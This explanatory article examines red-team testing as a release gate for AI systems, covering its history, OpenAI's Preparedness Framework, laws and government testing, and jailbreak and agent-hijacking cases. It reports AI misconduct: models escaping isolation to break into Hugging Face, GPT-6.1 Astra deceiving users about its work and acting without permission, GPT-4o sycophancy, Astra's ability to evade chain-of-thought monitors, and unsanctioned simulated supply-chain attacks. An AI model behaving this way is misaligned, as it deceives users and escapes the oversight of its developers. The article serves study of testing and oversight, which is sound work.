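# Red-team testing as a release gate for AI systems: what it catches, what it misses, and how it changes developers' incentives

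## What is red-team testing, and when does it act as a release gate?

Red-team testing is a structured attempt to make a system fail by acting as an adversary or a difficult user would. Before releasing an AI system, developers have people or programs try to make it produce harmful text, leak private data or take unintended actions. The testers report what worked, and many developers use the report to decide whether to release the system. The test acts as a release gate if its results can stop, delay or restrict the release.

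Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. A safeguard is anything a developer adds to prevent harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs, limiting access or monitoring use. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets around a model's safeguards. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows it against the user's wishes.

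### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red side played the Soviet Union and a blue side played the United States, and the US military was formally using the term "red team" by the 1960s. After the intelligence failures that preceded the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up permanent red-team units, and a school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge a plan's assumptions. This kind of red teaming involved argument as much as testing, and it could start before anyone had built anything.

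Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency formed red teams to assess classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work, using a term that American aerospace engineers had used in 1964 for specialists who look for every possible source of failure in a spacecraft subsystem. In a penetration test, a related practice, security experts try to break into a product and report how they got in. Defenders usually know that a penetration test is coming, but they get no warning of a security red team, which imitates a chosen adversary and may trick employees or walk into the building. A written agreement (the "rules of engagement") sets in advance which systems are off limits to the red team. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, call the imitation of adversaries the defining feature of red-teaming.

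According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red-teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In August 2023, thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models in a competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference, co-hosted by the White House. The challenges included making a model confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem and making it reveal a fake credit card number. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later observed that typing prompts until a model misbehaves is more like stress-testing software than breaking in. Defining red-teaming this narrowly leaves out attacks such as stealing the model or tampering with its training data.

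The term "red-teaming" still has no settled meaning. Participants from universities, government and industry at a December 2024 CSET workshop generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods, and they acknowledged that it had no best practices. CSET (2025) records that some testers dispute whether it must involve adversarial methods, because the term now also covers safety tests in which nobody imitates an attacker. The definition used here therefore includes difficult users, since an AI system can do damage even when its user is merely vague or in a hurry.

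### Benchmarks, capability evaluations and audits

Developers run several other checks before a release, and people often call all of them red-teaming. To see how the checks differ, suppose a company has built an email assistant, a language model that reads a user's incoming mail, drafts replies and can send messages on the user's behalf.

A benchmark for this assistant would be a fixed set of tasks with a score, such as the percentage of acceptable summaries it writes for 500 sample emails. The company tests every version on the same 500, so it can compare this month's score with last month's. Red-teamers have no fixed list and choose each attempt based on the one before. Two competent teams may well find different faults in the same product.

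A capability evaluation measures what the underlying model can do, such as whether it can write a convincing fraudulent letter with its safeguards switched off. In a red-team test of the product, testers try to get such a letter with the safeguards on. CSET found the boundary between the two particularly unclear in practice, with people using the terms interchangeably. It suggested that when testers are evaluating safeguards, they also try the model without them to see how much difference the safeguards make.

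An audit checks whether people followed procedures, such as restricting access to the test mailboxes or reviewing each change to the mail filter. A company could pass such an audit even if any stranger could take over its assistant. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, cite an older warning from the security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. This is probably because developers tell colleagues things they would not volunteer to an inspector.

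### Finding faults and deciding on a release

A red-team exercise can find faults for engineers to repair, and it can also inform a yes-or-no decision about shipping. Majumdar and colleagues describe both uses without separating them. They present red teaming as a collaborative, blame-free search for blind spots, after which an organisation need not address every risk identified. They also compare it to acceptance testing, the check in software development that determines whether a finished product is good enough to accept.

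When red-team testing is used both to find faults and to decide on release, a good result for one use can be a bad result for the other. Say the red team spends two weeks on the email assistant and reports fourteen faults, one of which lets a stranger obtain the user's private mail. The testers have done their work very well, and the product has failed. Had they reported nothing, the product would have passed, but nobody could tell from the report alone whether the assistant was sound or the testers were poor.

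Fault counts are hard to interpret for the same reason. A thorough team might find four faults in a product that has five, and a hurried team might find four in a product that has forty. Either way, an engineer can use the four as a repair list. But the person deciding on the release cares mostly about the remaining faults, and there is one in the first case and thirty-six in the second.

A test designed to guide repairs also tends to be a poor basis for a release decision, and vice versa. Testers who want to help with repairs should look where faults are plentiful, talk freely with the engineers and report each problem as they find it, so that the product improves during testing. A release decision requires evidence about one fixed version, covering all the harms that matter to the decision, including those where attacks rarely succeed. Repairs made partway through weaken that evidence,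 because no one has tested the final version as a whole. An engineer who knows of a weak spot also has good reason to mention it to a team that will help fix it, but somewhat less reason if the finding could delay the launch.

### The five parts of a gate

For a red-team exercise to work as a gate, someone has to settle which version is being tested, what the threat model is, what the threshold is, who decides, and what happens after a failure. Feffer and colleagues include most of these points, in different words, in the questions for organisers that they drew up from their survey of the field.

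The version means the whole product. Sinha and colleagues point out that most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and that attackers target whichever part is weakest. For the email assistant, the company would have to list the exact model, its standing instructions, the filter that screens incoming mail, and the permission to send messages without asking the user. If engineers swap in a newer model the day before launch, or let the assistant open attachments, the company will have tested a different product from the one it ships.

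A threat model is a statement of who might attack or misuse the system, with what means, and what harm would follow. The company might write down three cases:

- A stranger who knows only the user's address sends an email containing a prompt injection, hoping to receive copies of private mail.
- An account holder uses jailbreaks to make the assistant write fraudulent letters in bulk.
- An honest user in a hurry asks it to send a contract "to Sam" when the address book holds two Sams.

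The same document should list the attackers it leaves out, which here might include a thief with the user's unlocked phone or a dishonest employee of the company. It should also compare the testers' resources with the attacker's. Four people working for two weeks can reasonably approximate what a bored teenager would try, but not what a criminal group could do in a year.

The threshold is the line between pass and fail. It usually has to be a number, because a language model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack may work once in thirty tries. Our invented company could decide that a single leak of private mail, in any number of tries, fails the product. It could allow up to four usable fraudulent letters in 200 attempts, because a criminal has other ways to get a letter written, while a user cannot call back leaked mail. For the two Sams, it might require the assistant to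 ask which one is meant in at least 99 of 100 cases. All of these figures are debatable, but the company needs to write them down before testing starts, because a manager who picks the threshold after reading the results can pick one that the product meets.

Someone then has to decide whether to release the system. In the example, the red team reports its findings and the head of security makes the decision, while the head of product, whose launch date is at stake, gives an opinion. If the chief executive can overrule the head of security, the rules should include that power and require written reasons for using it. A report sent to twelve people is not a gate if none of them has the authority to stop the launch, though it may still lead to useful repairs.

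The email assistant has failed, since one of the fourteen faults exposes private mail and the threshold allows no such faults. The company can hold the launch until engineers have repaired the fault and testers have tried again. It can also release the assistant to a small group of users, or release it to everyone with sending switched off, so that users send the drafts themselves. Engineers could patch the fault by blocking the particular wording the testers used, but another wording may get through. Or they could make the assistant ask the user before sending any message. That comes closer to a root-cause fix, a change that removes a whole class of faults, provided users read what they approve, but it makes the assistant somewhat less convenient. Testers who only replay the old attack can't tell which of these repairs the engineers made.

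This last part of the gate carries more weight for AI than for most software. Engineers can often close an ordinary security hole with a small change to the code. Many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems, Sinha and colleagues note, have no known fix. Researchers have spent more than a decade on doctored images that fool image-recognition models, with little progress on making the models robust. Software has a few such cases too, and there the industry blocks the attacks it knows of and adds further layers of defence. A company whose AI product fails may therefore have no full repair to wait for, and must choose between restricting the product and accepting some of the risk. It is better to have agreed beforehand who makes that choice. (In secure-development practice, which spreads security work from design through to maintenance, a final test is only one of several places where the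 weakness could have come to light.)

### The 2023 executive order and its successor

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", including harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. Under this definition, dedicated teams would most often do the testing using adversarial methods, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this was broader than the usual meaning in security, because it covered more than security flaws and did not strictly require an adversarial approach.

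The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write guidelines for such tests within 270 days. It also directed the Commerce Department to require red-team results from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Until the government set more detailed technical conditions, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Until the NIST guidelines existed, companies were to report any tests they had run on certain subjects, including help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, and self-replication. The reporting clause resembled a release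 gate in some ways, but it set no threshold that a model had to meet and gave no official the power to hold back a release.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). On June 2, 2026, he signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. A legal analysis on Mondaq notes that the order expressly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, but that companies may find it hard to decline in practice because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputations. Government testing before release had already begun under Biden. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements under which NIST's Center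 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates major developers' models before release, chiefly for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Under these arrangements, the developer still decides whether to release the model.

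## How do test findings become a decision to release?

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April 2025, sets out how the company decides whether to release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of the day. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it was still using the framework's thresholds to judge models that September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of November 18, 2026, describes further reviews earlier in a model's life.

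### Which harms and which releases count

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three abilities that could cause such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. An email assistant that leaked its users' private mail would fall outside these rules, so OpenAI would have to catch the leak through its other safety checks. The company removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and now deals with political manipulation through usage rules and investigations.

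Each tracked ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. A model that crosses a threshold can still pass, but only if OpenAI has adequate safeguards in place, before release for a High model and already during development for a Critical one.

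The rules apply to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only employees will use them. A change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further, can also require a new assessment. A minor update usually doesn't need one if an earlier report already covers its risks. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, decides doubtful cases.

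### Measuring what the model can do

Testers begin with automated capability evaluations. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

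Each automated evaluation has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations. The group weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so the scores alone do not settle its conclusion.

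GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of autumn 2026, went through this step in public. On August 7 the company determined that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities, and it tightened controls on the work while it gathered evidence. On September 1, after more evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's 2025 framework had said that the company expected to update the document before any model became Critical, and that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. But OpenAI announced the rewrite only after it had concluded that Astra might already be Critical.

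### Testing the safeguards

If a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI must show that its safeguards are good enough. Staff list the ways severe harm could occur, match each with safeguards, and choose a measure of success for each safeguard. A Safeguards Report collects this material, along with an estimate of the remaining risk and any limits of the evidence.

Red-team testing supplies much of that evidence. For a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, OpenAI proposes recording attackers' "success per resources". Suppose three experts need forty hours to get past the refusals. The advisory group learns more from that figure than from knowing only that they succeeded, because it can compare the effort with what the attackers in the threat model could devote to an attack. For safeguards that rely on monitoring, testers can imitate a rogue agent and count how often the monitor detects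 it. OpenAI also lists the results of public jailbreak contests and how long engineers take to patch a newly discovered jailbreak.

The company used to rerun the capability evaluations with the safeguards switched on. It has abandoned that method and now calls it flawed, probably because a model can decline every question on a fixed list and still answer the same question in another form.

OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so that most releases will need little new stress-testing. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on the old results still holding for the new model. The framework has no fixed rule for retesting after a repair, although the advisory group can ask for more evaluation whenever it doubts a safeguard.

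In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to repair and retest its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Engineers strengthened the environments in which models learn, and testers attacked those environments. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to check how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

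### Red-teaming means different things at different steps

Feffer and colleagues surveyed industry cases and the research literature. They found that red-teaming exercises differ in their purpose (which is often vague), what they test, who does the testing, and what resources and methods the testers use. The exercises also differ in the decisions that follow, which may concern what to report, disclose or repair.

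OpenAI's red-team exercises inform different decisions. Experts may test a model that rarely refuses, to help the advisory group decide whether it has crossed a capability threshold. Others attack the model with its refusals and monitoring in place, to test whether those safeguards suffice. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems, which tests the containment around a model and helps determine whether training can safely continue. A failed attack is reassuring in the last two exercises, but in the first it may only mean that the experts did not elicit the model's full capabilities.

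A statement that a company "red-teamed the model before release" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. In its answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a questionnaire on how developers manage risk, OpenAI writes that it red-teams models after aligning them to human preferences and adds measures such as monitoring at the product level. If the red-teaming happens before those measures are added, it tests the model but not the product that users receive. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", though they think companies may use it effectively alongside other methods.

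### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and makes a recommendation. It can support the release, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks it to keep its proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which probably makes a restricted release more likely than an outright refusal.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair to one-year terms, and may decide without waiting for the group. The board of directors is the main check on these decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand information, and the full board can reverse them. How often the board uses this power matters a great deal, because the person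 who approves a risky release also answers for the company's revenue.

For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability results and its reasons for going ahead. Developers usually do this in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI may shorten or redact this information to protect safety or its intellectual property, so outsiders see the evidence OpenAI selects.

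In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out procedures comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI acknowledges that it modelled its pair of reports on similar ones at Anthropic. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy shown here. Google DeepMind's procedure relied on a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

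| Company and version | Who tests | What threshold applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff, with outside experts if a model seems to need deeper study | High or Critical capability in three areas | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from an internal group; the board can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic, 2025 (since replaced) | Staff, with advice from outside experts | Capability thresholds, each calling for stricter safeguards | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
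| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff, with outside testers for some models | "Critical capability levels" | A corporate governance body, which must find the safety case adequate |

All three companies tied their strictest checks to what a model can do, and all three kept the decision inside the company.

### Reviews before the release

A model can do damage before it is released. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's post of November 2026 describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment. Each review covers the safeguards as well as the model.

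During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model to behave well. It trains frontier models without live internet access. A Japanese news report on the post, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's chat system and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before internal deployment, the company tests the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and how easily monitors can spot it misbehaving. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of employees' past work with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant,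 to see how the new model would have acted. The model must also have the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that the public version will have.

Before external deployment, OpenAI runs more evaluations and, for its most advanced models, uses an automated system to attack the safeguards again. Outside organisations test the most capable models. Staff also review the alerts that monitors raised while employees used the model. These alerts may cover weeks of real work, which a short red-team exercise cannot reproduce. But employees seldom try to misuse the model, so the alerts are better evidence about accidents than about attacks.

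According to the post, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, whereas under the 2025 framework it assesses every release within the framework's scope.

OpenAI also reports that it has introduced safety cases, though these are at an early stage and it describes full safety cases as an aspiration. Guidelines it issued on September 29, 2026 cover one phase of training and neither kind of deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The newsletter thezvi notes that the guidelines call for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and for staff to record their dissent. On paper, then, starting such a training run requires more approvals than releasing the finished model does under the 2025 framework.

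### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in a May 2 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody identified the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version, a decision it later called wrong.

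The user trial was weak evidence and may have been misleading, because people tend to enjoy flattery and the trial could easily have counted the fault as an improvement. The Preparedness Framework would not have helped, because sycophancy is not one of its tracked dangers. The testers noticed something, but the company had not decided beforehand how much weight to give their impressions when these conflicted with the numbers. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence is a matter of judgement and the user trials look good.

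### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

Seventeen months later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, which had come out less than a month earlier. Beaumont reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, that the company's researchers had raised the security concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

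In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users the truth about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI dropped the release but hoped to train later models from the same base.

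Unlike red-team attacks, many alignment tests of this kind give the model an ordinary task and check whether it stays within its instructions and reports the result honestly. Attacks may have contributed to the decision, but the failings Jain described can occur without an attacker. This model could have passed a gate that tested only resistance to jailbreaks.

The two cases do not quite show that OpenAI had learned from GPT-4o to listen to its testers, because the evidence differed. In 2025 the measurements supported release, and the only evidence against it was some testers' impressions. In 2026 the researchers' concerns and the test results both weighed against release, which made refusal much easier to justify. The delay may also have been easier to accept than usual, since customers already had a recent flagship model. A better test of the promise that OpenAI made in 2025 would be a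 model with excellent scores that experienced testers distrust. The 2026 case does show that OpenAI had by then developed measurements for faults in a model's behaviour, and that a poor result could stop a release.

### What the law requires

Most of this procedure is voluntary. The clearest legal duty to red-team a model comes from Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to evaluate their "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests. A model is presumed to fall into this category if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The Act sets no pass mark for these tests and does not require official approval before release, but the European Commission can later order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

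Companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also bind companies that do not sign. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, explains how the company meets the code. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. It must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding.

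California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law largely lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds, but they can face penalties for breaking their published rules.

So it matters which document a company names as its framework. OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework, and it describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which goes beyond the law in places. California's requirement that companies follow their published rules therefore seems to apply only to the Frontier Governance Framework. That framework also has a lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the Preparedness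 Framework refers to thousands of deaths or injuries. But the Frontier Governance Framework applies to models in internal use only in some cases, so much of the staged review before release remains voluntary for OpenAI.

Federal arrangements are voluntary too. Under the executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government early access. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press reported as an agreement by the companies to "self-police". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, and it has engaged four outside organisations to begin them. Their reports may influence a release, but under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI's chief executive still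 makes the decision.

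## What kinds of fault does red-team testing catch?

Red-team testing has found faults that could have done real damage. Testers have worked out how to take over a user's ChatGPT session and get past filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. But several of the best-documented tests took place partly or wholly after launch, so they are better evidence of what skilled testers can find than of what a release gate stops.

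### Faults in the software around the model

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, and in January 2025 the team published its lessons from testing 100 products that use generative AI. The work covered 80 operations since 2021, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, plugins 16%, "copilots" (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%, and models on their own 24%.

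The targets included a lot of ordinary software, and the testers found ordinary software faults. The abstract of the team's BlueHat India talk, *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), puts traditional security failures ahead of prompt injection, which "gets all the attention". One example was a Copilot product with credentials, such as passwords or digital keys, in its source code. In another case, a jailbreak let an attacker run code through Code Interpreter, a tool that models use to write and run programs. The team also had to look for new faults as models gained new abilities. Once GPT-4o could handle audio and video, the testers assessed whether it might enter a romantic relationship with a user.

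Microsoft's percentages describe the products the team tested, not how many faults each one had or how many Microsoft fixed before release.

The US government's testers at CAISI found a fault in ChatGPT Agent that was partly in the software and partly in the model. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for users, in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that early access helped CAISI's team understand how the product was built, and that the team later attacked the released version. The team found two new vulnerabilities in the software but at first thought them useless because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the whole chain worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have used it to control the computer systems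 that the agent could reach in that session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. This was a very good result for red-team testing, but the product was already public, so the fault had escaped the release gate and reached users.

Another outside tester, the research organisation FAR.AI, had less success with the same product. It found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*. FAR.AI also criticised the design for relying heavily on monitoring the agent as it reasoned and used tools. If an attacker defeated the monitoring, little else might stop them. Criticism like this can be worth more than another working attack, because engineers can address the weakness before anyone finds a way to exploit it.

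### Ways past the safeguards

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. The tests covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and continued through their launches that July and August.

AISI had far better access than any outside attacker would have. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the internal rules on what counted as biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitored users. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week.

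AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, and others led it to change how it enforced its rules or to retrain its classifiers, the programs that screen text for forbidden content. One group of faults was in the product's configuration, which could let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI also put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns, before or around the same time. AISI still found faults to repair, which is a good argument for bringing in outside testers.

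OpenAI does not say how many of these reports came before each launch, or how long each repair took. The fix within one business day was for CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, and the biological safeguards may not have improved as quickly. According to OpenAI, by the end of the most intensive period AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and it set off many moderation flags while doing so. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

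Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and more vulnerabilities found afterwards. Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI similar access to its classifiers. Testers could start with an unprotected model and add safeguards step by step, and they saw the classifiers' scores as they worked.

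Early classifiers accepted certain false statements planted in a conversation, and Anthropic patched that weakness. When testers built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the usual detection methods, Anthropic fixed the root cause by redesigning the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. Anthropic was still using a third attack, which the testers had recently refined with an automated system, to improve its safeguards when it published the post in September 2025.

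NIST confirms that both companies made security improvements as a result of CAISI's work, but refers readers to the companies' own posts for details. The public record of these repairs therefore comes mainly from the companies that made them, which have an interest in presenting them well.

Safeguards do seem to have improved. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests, compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. But the strength of safeguards varied between models, and AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

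### The NIST exercise of October 2024

A public exercise gave its testers much less time. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence first ran an online qualifying round with NIST, in which 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in everyday settings, such as by trying to make a meal planner give harmful advice. For the second round, held in person at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, the organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). About 40 people took part, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, though that figure may include people other than the selected testers.

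Over two days, two teams of testers examined four systems submitted by their owners: Meta's language model Llama, the modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security product from Robust Intelligence. They found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in certain languages other than English. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks.

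Finding 139 ways past the safeguards in two days is remarkable, but several of them may come from the same fault. For example, if a model refuses a request in English but grants it in four other languages, the four failures may share one cause, and one repair might fix them all.

Kennedy and colleagues describe the targets as production models, so the exercise was not a release gate. The organisers wanted to assess both the systems and a NIST framework for classifying AI risks. The testers reportedly found some of the framework's categories too vague to use. Company representatives attended and could have taken the findings back to their engineers, but neither Kennedy and colleagues nor The Decoder reports what the companies fixed.

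A participant writes in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025) that the testers' report on the vulnerabilities was finished but never published. According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had also been very difficult under President Biden. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment, so the reported reasons come only from unnamed sources. Because the report was not published, developers who had not attended lost the chance to check their own products for the same weaknesses.

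### Actions that nobody requested

In 2026 AISI also tested whether models would do harm without an attacker. These tests are closer to the ordinary-use tests that contributed to OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra than to a search for jailbreaks.

AISI had access to GPT-6 Astra before its release on September 3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same day, reports some of AISI's results. AISI studied how far people could monitor the model by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before an answer. Astra could solve much harder maths problems without writing out any working than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could. It was also better at controlling the content of its chain of thought, keeping to a given constraint in 93% of samples, against 48% for Sol. AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not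 test whether it would. AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

OpenAI disclosed this weakness and released the model. The test informed the decision to release it but did not lead to a fix. Readers of the system card could at least see the problem and the limits of AISI's study of it.

AISI also found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that the victim will install from another source. The finding became public on September 28, more than three weeks after the rollout began. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), reports that a pre-release version completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off, so these rates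 apply to the model rather than the protected product.

OpenAI's own tests had given the opposite answer about which model was worse. Engineers gave the two models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier but forbidden target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that a zero in this test was limited evidence about other tasks, and AISI's result supports that caution. Two careful teams had asked roughly the same question and disagreed, so anyone deciding on a release would want both results beforehand.

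In 2026, AISI also measured the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. These were capability evaluations, so a high score was not in itself a fault. One routine cyber test did expose a fault when AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack.

### What makes a fault catchable

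Testers are most likely to catch a fault if they can trigger it repeatedly with little effort. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so a few tries were enough to demonstrate it, and engineers could use the same attack to test their fix. A fault that appears only after weeks of conversation with one user would take far more effort to find.

Testers also need to agree on what counts as a failure. That is easy when a stranger can take control of a user's session, but harder with flattery or bias. In GPT-4o's case, some testers sensed that something was off but couldn't say what. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, raises the question of who gets to define problematic behaviour. A company's written policy can settle this for testers, but users may still disagree.

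To be caught, a fault must also fall within the team's threat model. CAISI's two software flaws seemed harmless until the team considered an attacker who could also hijack the agent. If one team had examined only the software and another only the model, both might have passed the product.

Finally, the fault must have a remedy, even if it is only a limit on access. Without one, developers can use the finding to decide whether to release the product, but not to improve it.

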